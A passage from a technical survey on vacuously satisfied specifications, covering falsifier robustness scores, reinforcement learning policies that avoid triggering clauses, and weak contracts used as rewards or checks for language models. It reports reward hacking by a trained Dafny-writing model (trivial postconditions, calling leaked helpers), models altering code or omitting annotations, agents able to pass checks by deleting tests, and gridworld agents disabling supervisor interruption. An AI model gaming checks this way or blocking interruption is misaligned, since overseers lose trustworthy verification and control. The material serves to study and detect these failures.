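| 120 | 60 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 120 | 0 | −20 | −50 | 0 |

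An infinite output robustness means that no change to the brake could alter the result, so the run is vacuous. The new scores also describe the violation better. The ordinary robustness of −20 measures how much the test bench would have to lower the speed to remove the violation, while the output robustness of −50 measures how far the brake force was from its threshold.

Ferrère and colleagues tested the scores on the Toyota engine model with a similar requirement, whose antecedent is a throttle increase of more than 10°. They started from an increase of 10.1°, and the searches using each score found the same violation. They then expressed the throttle angle in revolutions instead of degrees, which does not change the meaning of the requirement. The threshold of 10° became 0.028 revolutions, and ordinary robustness stayed at 0.028 for all 100 simulations. That was the margin by which a constant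 throttle avoided the antecedent, so changing the size of the increase did not change the score. The search using output robustness found a violation after 88 simulations.

On a model of a hydrogen fuel cell system, falsification found no violation with either score. Output robustness is also infinite on a vacuous run, so it gives an optimizer no guidance there. A falsifier could first reduce the input vacuity to 0 and then reduce the output robustness, much as in the two-phase search.

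The scores apply to any STL formula with declared inputs and outputs, but they miss vacuity when the antecedent depends on an output. For example, "the car shifts into first" is a condition on an output because the transmission chooses its own gear. A run without such a shift never tests the requirement. Its input vacuity is 0, so the tool would classify it as non-vacuous, but the antecedent check finds such runs.

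### Falsifiers in the 2026 competition

The competition still uses requirements of this kind. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) lists eight participating tools. The benchmarks include the engine requirement about sudden throttle changes and four transmission requirements of the form "after a shift into this gear, the car stays in it for 2.5 seconds". The organizers check that every submitted input violates its requirement, so vacuous runs do not count.

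CRLFal, a new participant, uses reinforcement learning to build the input step by step. After each step, it analyzes how the system's current behaviour contributes to a violation and uses the result as a reward. This gives the learner more detailed feedback than a single robustness value.

Another tool, ATheNA, combines robustness with a score that an engineer writes by hand for each requirement. For the engine, robustness has a weight of 20%. The handwritten score favours a throttle signal that drops from above 40° to a low angle and then rises above 40° again, which makes the antecedent true. For the requirement about staying in first gear, robustness has no weight, and the handwritten score specifies a pattern of acceleration and braking. ATheNA's developers found these patterns by reverse-engineering the models, so the method depends on someone already knowing how to trigger the requirement.

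## Auditing reinforcement learning policies for unused clauses

A falsifier uses a formula's score to look for faults in a finished controller, while *reinforcement learning* can use a formula to train the controller. A learner tries actions in an environment, receives a number called a reward after each step, and gradually finds a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible. An *episode* is one attempt, from a starting state to a fixed end. If the reward depends on a formula, the learner settles on whichever way of satisfying the formula earns the most reward, and that way can be vacuous.

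### From a formula to a reward

Numerical rewards are hard to choose by hand, which is one reason to use formulas. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which an agent should reach a goal without ever hitting an obstacle. One route always hits an obstacle once. On the other, the agent slips with probability 0.3 and stays in contact with an obstacle forever, but otherwise hits nothing. The second route is better because it succeeds 70% of the time, while the first never does.

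However, changing the size of the contact penalty cannot make the learner prefer the second route. The learner gives each step 0.8 times the weight of the one before, so endless contact counts as five contacts. A 0.3 chance of endless contact therefore counts as 1.5 contacts on average, which is worse than one certain contact. The formula ¬b U g, "no contact before the goal", ranks the routes correctly if the learner maximizes the probability of satisfying it.

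Formulas about an unlimited future cause a different problem, because no finite amount of training can distinguish an action that always keeps the agent safe from one that fails extremely rarely. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) proves that no learner can guarantee finding the best policy for such formulas. Many methods therefore use LTL over finite traces, where F g means "g before the episode ends".

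Suppose an agent that activates a device must later reset it: G(act → F reset). The formula becomes a reward as follows:

1. A tool translates the formula into a *monitor*, a small automaton that reads the facts true at each step. This one needs two states, "nothing owed" and "reset owed".
2. The monitor starts in "nothing owed". An activation moves it to "reset owed", and a reset moves it back.
3. The learner sees the monitor's state as well as its own position, so it can act differently when it owes a reset.
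4. If the episode ends in "nothing owed", the monitor accepts the trace and the learner receives a reward of 1. Otherwise it receives 0.

This scheme is called *sparse acceptance* because the only reward comes at the end. A learner may need many episodes to find that reward by chance, and *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) still attributes the difficulty of such learning to sparse reward. Other schemes give more detailed feedback than pass or fail. For example, *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Li, Ma and Belta, 2017) uses a robustness score for the whole episode as the reward.

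### Why the reward can favour vacuity

The monitor for the reset clause starts in an accepting state, so an agent that never activates the device earns the full reward for this clause.

Suppose an agent that activates the device resets it with probability 0.9. Activating it once then scores 0.9 on average, and activating it in two separate situations, each with the same chance of success, scores 0.81. Avoiding the device scores 1. *SpecRLBench* (2026), a benchmark for learning from specifications, defines an optimal policy as one that maximizes the probability of satisfying the formula, so avoiding the device is optimal under that definition.

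The difference is larger early in training. If an untrained agent completes the reset only one time in ten, activating scores 0.1. An agent that learns to avoid activating at this stage may never practise the reset enough to reach 0.9.

Rewarding the agent at every step can make matters worse. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, describe a merchant who gathers wood and ore to sell at a market. A rule forbids taking wood from trees, and the merchant receives a bonus r at every step on which the rule still holds. They compare three policies:

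- The merchant obeys the rule and sells only ore.
- The merchant ignores the rule and sells both wood and ore.
- The merchant stays among bandits and keeps trying to escape, which always fails.

The last policy satisfies the rule vacuously because the merchant never reaches a tree, and it collects the bonus for longer. If each step has 0.9 times the weight of the one before, obeying is better than taking the wood only if r is above 103, and better than staying with the bandits only if r is below 60, so no bonus works. In the experiments, agents did prolong their episodes this way and got stuck in cycles.

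A synthesis tool can exploit a formula just as easily. In *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures* (2018), the robot vacuum cleaner "wins" by ending the run at its first move.

### Measuring vacuity in a learned policy

Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, applies vacuity checks to learned policies. The main example is FrozenLake, a standard exercise in which an agent crosses a grid without falling into holes. This version also has an activation square and a reset square, and the formula is

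**F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G(act → F reset)**

Two paths reach the goal in eight moves and avoid every hole. One crosses the activation square and later the reset square, while the other avoids the activation square. Both satisfy the formula and earn the same task reward, so an ordinary evaluation would score them equally.

The replacement test distinguishes the two paths. Replacing reset with false turns the last clause into G ¬act, "never activate". The other path violates this new formula, but the path that avoids the activation square still satisfies it, so that path satisfies the original clause whether or not a reset occurs.

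A policy can produce different traces in different episodes, so Bacchiani measures how often the clause goes unused. The *conditional vacuity* V of a policy is the share of its successful episodes that would still satisfy the formula after the replacement. If a policy succeeds in 80 of 100 episodes and needs the reset in 20 of those 80, V is 60/80, or 0.75. V is undefined for a policy that never succeeds, which is a case of failure rather than vacuity.

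A high V may be due to the environment rather than the learned policy. If a wall surrounded the activation square, for example, every successful policy would have a V of 1. Bacchiani therefore calculates the *environmental floor*, the lowest V among all policies that satisfy the formula with at least a given probability. Any vacuity above the floor was avoidable. In FrozenLake the floor is 0, because the path through both squares always succeeds.

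Even when a policy could avoid vacuity, using the clause might require a longer route. A further statistic, *excess vacuity*, is the policy's V minus the average V of other learned policies that perform about as well. Policies meet this standard if their success probabilities are within 0.02 of each other and their task rewards differ by no more than 5% of the possible range.

### How the reward affected the result

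Bacchiani trained 50 policies with each of three rewards. One was the ordinary task reward, which ignores the formula. Another was sparse acceptance. The third, *acceptance-distance shaping*, adds a payment whenever the monitor gets closer to acceptance and takes it back when the monitor moves away. The table shows the excess vacuity of the reset clause in FrozenLake:

| Reward | Mean excess vacuity | 95% interval |
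|---|---|---|
| Sparse acceptance | +0.237 | +0.145 to +0.325 |
| Task only | −0.073 | −0.190 to +0.033 |
| Acceptance-distance shaping | −0.165 | −0.270 to −0.060 |

With sparse acceptance, the clause went unused about 24 percentage points more often than in comparable policies, and the difference was positive for 44 of the 50 policies. With shaping, the clause went unused less often than in comparable policies. For the task reward, the interval for the difference includes zero.

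The 0.9 calculation does not explain this result. Moves in this version of FrozenLake always work, so an agent can always complete the reset and both paths score 1. Sparse acceptance and shaping also have the same optimal policies. The difference must therefore come from how the learner chooses among equally good policies during training. It persisted when Bacchiani changed the reward size, the learning settings and the learning algorithm.

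No other world showed such a difference. In Taxi, an agent picks up and drops off a passenger, and a maintenance warning obliges it to visit a certain location. All the policies avoided the warning, whatever the reward, so none of them triggered the obligation. Bacchiani calls this *invariance* and advises against crediting the learner with the behaviour. But the label applies whenever all the policies agree, and Taxi had five per reward, so their agreement does not prove that the environment forced them to avoid the warning.

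In OfficeWorld, an agent collects coffee and mail and delivers them to an office without touching the decorations. An unobstructed route around the decorations made the clause about avoiding them easy to satisfy under every reward. In another test, the formula allowed the agent to collect either the coffee or the mail first. All 300 policies succeeded, and each of the two orders went unused in about half of them, with no clear difference between rewards. This vacuity is harmless, because an agent that collects the coffee first does not need the other order.

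The AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from DeepMind, mostly revealed failures rather than vacuity:

- **Safe Interruptibility:** The agent must reach a goal without pressing a button that prevents a supervisor from interrupting it. With the task reward, 47 of 50 policies pressed the button. With either formula-based reward, none did, and they satisfied the formula half the time, which is the maximum possible here.
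- **Absent Supervisor:** The agent must avoid a punishable action even when no supervisor is present. All the policies trained with shaping satisfied the formula with certainty. All the others satisfied it only half the time.
- **Whisky and Gold:** Drinking whisky makes the agent's later moves unreliable. Only 27 of the 50 policies with the task reward reliably avoided it, compared with all of those with a formula-based reward. Longer training with the task reward closed the gap.

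Bacchiani's paper is a single-author preprint, and its evidence that the reward affects vacuity comes from one small grid with an added clause. The learners store a separate value for every combination of state and action, which is impossible for a robot with a camera. In larger environments, engineers could estimate V by running the policy many times and checking the traces. The environmental floor would be much harder to estimate because it depends on every possible policy, not just the trained one.

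### Why weakening a clause and retraining may show nothing

To find out whether a clause influenced training, an engineer might weaken it, train a new policy and compare the two. In FrozenLake, replacing reset with true makes the last clause trivially true, so the weaker formula is F goal ∧ G ¬hole. This is mutation testing applied to the training objective, but Bacchiani proves that it can be uninformative:

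1. Every trace that satisfies the stronger formula also satisfies the weaker one.
2. A policy that is certain to satisfy the stronger formula is therefore certain to satisfy the weaker one too.
3. Sparse acceptance pays at most 1, and this policy earns 1 under both formulas, so it is optimal for both.

Both training runs can end with the same policy, such as the one that avoids the activation square. If the policies differ, the learner may just have broken a tie differently.

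The proof extends to the shaped reward because the intermediate rewards cancel out. If the monitor moves closer to acceptance and then away again, the learner gains a reward and then loses it. The total depends only on where the monitor starts and ends, so maximizing the shaped reward still maximizes the probability of acceptance.

The problem remains even if the reset is unreliable and works, for example, only 90% of the time, because a policy that never activates the device satisfies the stronger formula with certainty. The theorem therefore applies whenever the agent can complete the task while avoiding the trigger, which is when an engineer would suspect vacuity.

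Some weakened formulas are unsuitable for a simpler reason. In F(a ∨ b), replacing either a or b with true gives the same result, so retraining could not show which of them mattered. Bacchiani checked 173 published specifications for such problems, 149 from the DeepLTL project and 24 from work on *reward machines*, which are automata that assign rewards. The specifications contained 4,526 occurrences of subformulas that an engineer might weaken, of which only 631 (14%) passed the check. For 3,482 occurrences, weakening gave the same formula as weakening another occurrence.

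A control experiment showed that training influence is detectable with a better comparison. One formula required the agent to visit the activation square in FrozenLake and the other forbade it, so neither formula implies the other and no policy can satisfy both. All 50 policies trained on each formula learned to satisfy it, and the two groups visited clearly different squares. The measured distance between the groups was 0.618, compared with a threshold of 0.026 for chance differences between training runs. The method can therefore detect some training influence, but opposite instructions are an easy case. The experiment does not show whether the method would detect the influence of a single clause in a long specification.

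### Evidence from other learners

Very little independent work measures vacuity in policies learned by neural networks or robots. A few papers on other questions contain related evidence.

*Encoding formulas as deep networks* (2020) trained neural networks to follow instructions written as LTL formulas. In one of its two environments, most randomly generated formulas were trivially satisfied unless the researchers selected difficult ones. A high success rate on the unselected formulas would have been weak evidence that the network understood them.

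Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, trained neural networks to play Pac-Man under two conflicting rules. One rule forbids eating ghosts, and the other requires eating one before the score reaches 100. With the DQN learning algorithm, the agent broke the second rule in 41% of games and ate an average of 0.09 ghosts per game, so it broke neither rule in at least half the games.

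The agent could meet the requirement to eat a ghost without eating one only if its score never reached 100. The deadline then never came, so the requirement held vacuously in those games. The agent may have learned to stay below 100, or it may have lost early, since it won only 18% of its games. An agent trained with a different algorithm, PPO, usually ate a ghost and won 82%.

An agent can also make a rule vacuous by causing an exception to it. *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning* (Alcaraz, Neufeld et al., 2025) calls this *norm avoidance*. In an example from *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a tram may exceed the speed limit only when it is late. It earns more by waiting at a stop for extra passengers, which makes it late and allows it to speed. The rule is G(on time → ¬speeding), and the tram satisfies it by making the antecedent false.

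### Remedies and their side effects

If designers want the situation in the antecedent to occur, they can require it in the specification. Adding F act to the FrozenLake formula would make every successful policy activate the device and then reset it. But if the reset works only 90% of the time, the best possible success rate falls from 100% to 90%. Such a requirement also makes no sense when the antecedent describes a hazard, as in one of Bacchiani's formulas, which requires the agent to eventually get away from an enemy if one comes near.

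Giving the agent a bonus for handling the situation has the same drawback. In the earlier example, where activating the device scores 0.9, suppose the agent receives a bonus B for each successful reset. It now earns 0.9 × (1 + B) by activating the device and 1 by avoiding it. Any bonus above about 0.11 makes activation the better choice, even though it breaks the rule one time in ten. With the enemy clause, the agent would learn to approach enemies to earn the bonus for retreating.

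To fix this, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan punish violations instead of rewarding compliance, so the merchant gains nothing by staying among the bandits. Under a simple ban on eating ghosts in Pac-Man, penalties reduced the number the DQN agent ate from 3.7 per game to less than 0.01. But an agent can still escape the risk of a penalty by avoiding the trigger. Neufeld and colleagues describe a self-driving car that stays in the garage because its highest priority is to avoid collisions and any trip carries some risk.

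They therefore let a large gain on a lower priority outweigh a small loss on a higher one, and search for suitable penalties by training many policies. AIhub's *Combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025) lists other drawbacks of the original penalty method, including trial-and-error tuning and retraining the agent whenever the rules change.

Alcaraz tested three methods that record whether the agent itself caused an exception. The agent first minimizes outright violations, then avoids taking advantage of exceptions it caused, and only then considers the task reward. The policy with the highest reward behaved as intended in one of six small examples, while the best of the three methods did so in all six. That method also needs a list of the agent's legitimate goals, because an agent may have a good reason to do something that also creates an exception.

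An engineer can force the trigger during a test without changing the reward. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) does this for an obligation that arises only after the agent has strayed from its intended route. The researchers forced the agent off the route and verified that it then had an obligation to return to the start. This establishes what the agent ought to do. To measure what a trained policy does, an engineer could start FrozenLake episodes on the activation square and count how often the policy completes the reset.

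A policy that has always avoided the square will probably fail this test, because it has had little practice at what comes next. Starting some training episodes there would give it that practice without rewarding the agent for seeking out the square. However, the engineer has to choose realistic starting states. If an enemy appears beside the agent in a position it could never reach in normal play, the agent may be training for situations that never occur.

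When two policies perform equally well, Bacchiani recommends preferring the one that exercises the clause. That is reasonable if the clause covers a routine obligation, but if it covers a hazard, this would mean choosing the policy that runs into danger more often. In that case, it is safer to choose a policy that avoids the hazard and also passes a test in which the hazard is unavoidable.

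## Weak specifications as rewards and checks for language models

Language models now write specifications for existing programs, and specifications help decide whether the programs and proofs that language models produce are rewarded or approved. In both cases, a program or proof can be verified against a specification that requires almost nothing. For example, the Dafny postcondition `ensures true` holds whatever the program returns. A language model that writes this postcondition adds no requirement, and a language model trained with it as the reward can earn full marks for any answer.

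### Training on a verifier's verdict

Tan (2026), in the MIT master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to write Dafny programs. Each task consisted of a programming problem in English, a Dafny contract and an empty method body for the language model to fill in. There were 618 tasks for training and another 265 for validation. The reward for an answer was:

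- 1 if the program compiled and Dafny verified it,
- 0.1 if it compiled but failed verification,
- 0 if it did not compile, changed the contract or switched verification off.

The average reward on the validation tasks rose from 2.2% to 58.1% of the maximum. Both figures include partial credit for compiling, so they can be higher than the share of programs that verified. That share was between 53% and 58% at the end and may have been zero at the start.

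Tan then read the answers to five validation tasks at successive points in training. The answers had become short and had settled into repeated templates. Tan found three ways of earning reward without doing the intended work:

- **Trivial postconditions:** In a task about packing cowbells, the contract required only that the result was not negative. The language model returned 0.
- **Leaked solutions:** In a task about the area of a farm, the contract included a helper function that calculated the answer. The language model called this function.
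- **Templates that compile:** The partial credit rewarded programs that compiled, whether or not they came close to a solution.

None of these answers changes the contract, so the rule against tampering did not catch them. The cowbell program, which gives wrong results, is more serious than the farm program, which is correct and only avoids finding the formula.

The training method makes it easy to learn from weak contracts. It samples eight answers to each task and reinforces those that score above the group's average, so a task teaches nothing if all eight score the same. Suppose only verified programs earn a reward, and each answer verifies with probability p. The chance that the eight scores differ is

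**1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸**

This is about 8% for a demanding task that the language model solves 1% of the time, and over 99% for a task with a weak contract that it satisfies half the time. Early in training, most of the useful comparisons therefore come from easy tasks, and many of those may be easy because their contracts are weak.

Five tasks are too few to show how much of the rise to 58.1% came from exploiting weak contracts. Tan responded by filtering the data. Claude Opus 4.5 rated 2,334 tasks from a larger benchmark on their difficulty, how well the contract matched the English description and how much of the solution the contract gave away. Only 1,149 tasks passed, including 196 of the 677 from the original source.

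### Comparing the results before and after filtering

Tan reports a later improvement on the filtered tasks, from 9.7% to 31.1%. It looks like a continuation of the first result, but the figures come from different systems and measure different things:

| Training run | Tasks | Parameters | Attempts per task | Measure | Before training | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | Unfiltered | 7 billion | 1 | Average reward | 2.2% | 58.1% | 53.9% |
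| After filtering | Filtered | 7 billion | 1 | Average reward | 0.3% | 24.7% | 9.7% |
| With error messages | Filtered | 30 billion | Up to 4 | Tasks verified | 5.4% | 32.5% | 31.1% |

The rise from 2.2% to 58.1% is one language model's improvement from before training to its best checkpoint. The figures 9.7% and 31.1% are the final results of two different systems. The later system used a larger language model, which could read Dafny's error messages and try again up to three times. Training raised that system's share of verified tasks from 5.4% to 31.1%.

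The drop from 58.1% to 9.7% does not measure exploitation either, because the filter removed easy tasks as well as weak contracts, and the run on filtered tasks had reached 24.7% before it deteriorated.

The later system didn't gain much from repairing its mistakes either. In the validation logs, 87 of the 90 successful attempts at a task verified on the first try. Tan acknowledges that too many things changed at once to credit the error messages with the improvement.

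### Rewarding a contract for what it rejects

If the language model writes the contract as well, a verifier's verdict is a poor reward, because `ensures true` always passes. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, address this with a *completeness score*, the share of known wrong outputs that a contract rejects. The language model receives a Dafny program without its contract and has to write one. Before training, a tool prepares the wrong outputs:

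1. Another language model suggests inputs for the program.
2. The tool runs the program on these inputs and records the outputs.
3. The other language model suggests plausible wrong outputs for the same inputs.

One example is a method that returns the largest number in an array, or −1 if the array is empty. Contract A applies only to non-empty arrays and requires the result to be at least as large as every element. Contract B also applies to empty arrays and adds that the result for a non-empty array must be one of its elements.

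| Input | Correct output | Wrong output | Contract A | Contract B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 14 | Accepts | Rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 100 | Accepts | Rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 3 | Rejects | Rejects |
| [] | −1 | 99 | Accepts | Accepts |

A scores 1/4 and B scores 3/4, although the method satisfies both. A accepts 99 for the empty array because its precondition is false there, so it does not constrain the result. This is antecedent failure. To score 4/4, the contract also has to state that the result for an empty array is −1.

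Half of the maximum reward depends on this score. The other half is for producing a usable program (0.05), compiling (0.15) and verifying (0.30). Without a special rule, a trivial contract such as `ensures true` would earn 0.5, while a serious attempt that compiled but failed verification would earn only 0.2. Huang and colleagues therefore give trivial contracts no reward.

They also count rejected outputs only if the contract verifies. Otherwise, a contract could earn credit with the postcondition `ensures false`, which rejects every output, right or wrong. In a test on a small language model, removing the reward for verification raised the completeness score from 22.2% to 29.4%, but fewer contracts verified than before reinforcement learning.

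On the main benchmark, with eight attempts per program, training raised the share of programs with a verified contract from 11.2% to 16.8% and the completeness score from 21.4% to 27.0%. Huang and colleagues report these as relative gains of 50% and 26%, but more than four fifths of the programs still had no verified contract.

The SpecRL paper compares its reward with one that gives full credit to any contract provably at least as strong as a reference contract. In one example, a method searches a list for an item. The reference contract requires only that the item be in the list if the method returns true, so returning false is always acceptable. This contract rejected two of eight wrong outputs. The language model trained with the reference-based reward added a requirement to return true if the first element matches. Its contract earned full credit but rejected only five of the eight.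 The model trained with the SpecRL reward wrote a contract that covered every position and rejected all eight.

The completeness score compares a contract with the program, though, not with what the programmer wanted. If the program has a bug, the highest-scoring contract describes the bug. The score can also favour contracts that are too strict. Suppose a search for 4 in the list [1, 4, 4, 6] is allowed to return either matching position, and the program returns the second. If the tool uses the first position as a "wrong" output, a contract that correctly allows both gets a lower score.

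### Using tests and mutants to expose weak specifications

That search example comes from *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (Faria, Trigo and colleagues, 2026), which uses a program's existing tests to check its generated contract. The test for it accepts either position. Dafny has to prove each test from the contract alone, so the proof fails if the contract has contradictory preconditions or is too weak to guarantee the expected result.

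The approach resembles IronSpec's spec-testing proofs, but it uses existing tests. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together produced annotations that passed for 98.2% of 110 programs, with up to eight rounds of repair. These annotations include contracts and the additional facts required for Dafny's proofs. An incomplete contract can still pass the tests, for example if its postcondition only lists the test cases and their results.

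Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications*, measured how often generated assertions are useful as well as well-formed. They prompted Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to insert assertions at intermediate points in correct programs, and scored the assertions from 0 to 1:

- 0.89 for being well-formed and executable,
- 0.63 for holding when the correct program runs,
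- 0.26 for rejecting mutants.

An assertion that a list's length is at least 0 is well-formed but useless. Each mutant had a one-line bug and passed some tests but failed others. A mutant counted against an assertion only if the bug came before the assertion and the run could reach it, so bugs that the assertion could not have detected do not explain the low score.

Le-Anh and colleagues then trained the language model on assertions that had held on correct programs and rejected at least 90% of the relevant mutants. On new problems, its scores rose to 0.68 for rejecting mutants and 0.81 for holding on correct programs. A 7-billion-parameter version scored higher for rejecting mutants, at 0.78, but only 0.44 for holding on correct programs. Readers need to consider both scores together, because an assertion that fails on every program also rejects every mutant.

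### Finding the weak part of a contract

A single score does not show whether the precondition or the postcondition needs to change. Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026) therefore score the two separately in *Spec-Harness*. They first examined 14,936 verifier-accepted Java contracts written by language models and older tools. Of these, 22.7% had no postcondition, and 5.6% came with program code that the language model had altered. One combination of prompt and language model got 255 programs past the verifier by returning them without any annotations.

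Spec-Harness then tests each contract on specific inputs and outputs:

| Score | What the contract should do | Meaning of a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition correctness | Accept inputs on which the program works | The precondition is too strong |
| Precondition completeness | Reject inputs on which the program fails | The precondition is too weak |
| Postcondition correctness | Accept correct outputs | The postcondition is wrong |
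| Postcondition completeness | Reject wrong outputs | The postcondition is too weak |

For each test, the verifier tries to prove that the contract accepts the test's values and, separately, that it rejects them. If neither proof succeeds, the tool leaves the test out of the score. Only 35.6% of the verified contracts scored at least 0.75 for both the correctness and the completeness of their postcondition.

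Two doctoral students rated 100 contracts without seeing the scores, and this threshold matched their agreed verdict on 67. Most of the other 33 involved preconditions that reject valid inputs, which the threshold does not count directly.

Misu and colleagues also examined an older completeness score from the FormalBench benchmark. The score counts how many mutants, which are copies of the program with small changes, fail verification against the contract. On the contracts where the score was defined, only 27% of the detections came from the postcondition rejecting the mutant. Another 32% were timeouts, and 40% were other verification failures in the changed code. Such failures gave even an empty contract a score of 0.09 on one program. Two mutants of that program behaved exactly like the original, so no correct contract could score 1.

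Despite these distortions, the older score ranked contracts well. On the 55 contracts that both methods could score, it correlated at 0.72 with the students' completeness ratings, compared with 0.45 for Spec-Harness's postcondition score. The older score's main drawback is that it does not show an engineer or a language model what to change.

Misu and colleagues then gave the Spec-Harness scores to coding agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, and tested the finished contracts on inputs and outputs the agents had not seen. With OpenAI's Codex, the share of tasks that ended in a verified contract with both postcondition scores at 0.75 or above rose from 60% to 75% on one benchmark and from 25% to 41% on another.

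The gains for Anthropic's Claude Code were smaller, from 52% to 62% and from 23% to 28%, and the increase on the second benchmark was not statistically significant. It also produced fewer contracts that verified at all, down from 86% to 74% and from 68% to 45%. In 37 tasks, it submitted a contract that met the score target but failed verification.

### Theorems with contradictory hypotheses

Houdini, a tool that predates language models, had the most verified contracts in this study. It starts with a large set of candidate conditions and removes those that the verifier refutes. On one benchmark, 94% of its contracts verified, but only 2% of the tasks had a contract that reached the postcondition threshold. A verifier assumes preconditions instead of proving them, so it never refutes one, and contradictory preconditions accumulate. Of Houdini's verified contracts with a postcondition, 90.7%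 had a precondition that rejected every valid input.

The same defect can occur when a language model translates mathematics problems from English into theorems for a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs. Suppose a problem asks for a proof that n = 2, given that n is a positive integer with n² = 4. A faulty translation might turn the equation into the hypothesis "every integer k satisfies k² = 4". This is false for k = 0, so anything follows from it, including n = 2 and n = 7. A language model could then earn a reward for a proof that only exploits this false hypothesis.

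A filter can look for this with a smoke test, which replaces the theorem's conclusion with "false" and runs an automatic prover on the result. If the prover finds a proof within a time limit, the filter discards the theorem or sends it back for correction. In the example, the prover would set k to 0, obtain 0 = 4 and derive "false".

As with programs, the prover can miss a contradiction. A language model that improves during training may later find it, so the test is worth repeating with the strongest prover available.

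The filter also misses mistranslations whose hypotheses are consistent. For instance, if the translation dropped the condition n² = 4, the theorem would be false but would still pass the filter. Proofs by contradiction cause false alarms here too. One way to state that no fraction has a square of 2 is to assume that p/q does and ask for a proof of "false". The filter would discard this theorem unless someone had marked it as an exception.

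### Checks that an agent has finished

Many agent frameworks end a step when the agent reports that it has finished. In the preprint *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) propose relying instead on a separate check that the agent cannot edit. They prove that their system marks a step as done only if its check has passed. The usefulness of this guarantee depends on how well the checks detect unfinished or incorrect work.

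Bhardwaj and colleagues call a check vacuous if it passes when the thing it checks is absent. Suppose an agent has to repair a program, and the check is that no test in a certain folder fails. The agent can pass by deleting the tests, so the check should also require the tests to be there.

A check can be vacuous in a less obvious way if it fails to find the items it should test. One check was meant to catch invented legal citations by comparing every citation in a document with a reference list, but it also used that list to build the search pattern for finding citations. An invented citation to a series of law reports missing from the list did not match the pattern, so the check never examined it.

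Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 vacuous checks in 57 agent workflows from their own catalogue, which they had already reviewed and released. They tested no other agent framework, so the figure does not show how common such checks are elsewhere.

To test the repaired checks, they damaged finished work in ways that should make each check fail. The program that produced these mutants had no access to the checks, and the type of damage determined in advance that each mutant was bad. The repaired checks rejected all 209 mutants, which by the usual statistical calculation puts the false-accept rate (the share of bad work that passes) at no more than 1.8%.

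That limit applies only to mutations of the same kinds. The mutants had also guided the repairs, so the checks were in effect fitted to them. When Bhardwaj and colleagues applied a new family of mutations to the unchanged checks, the false-accept rate was 23.3%. They call the earlier result saturation, meaning that once engineers have fixed everything a set of mutants can reveal, a perfect score on that set is little evidence about other faults. Completeness scores used as rewards carry a similar risk. A language model trained against one set of wrong outputs may learn to reject only those kinds, which is a reason to test it on kinds it has not seen.

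Bhardwaj and colleagues describe another defect, *self-attestation*, which neither family of mutants could reveal. The work exists and the check is strict, but the value it examines comes from the party under judgment. The researchers found three cases in their own software. In one, a test of a platform's installation policy queried a stand-in instead of the platform. Requiring the work to exist does not help, so the check has to get the value from a source that the party does not control.
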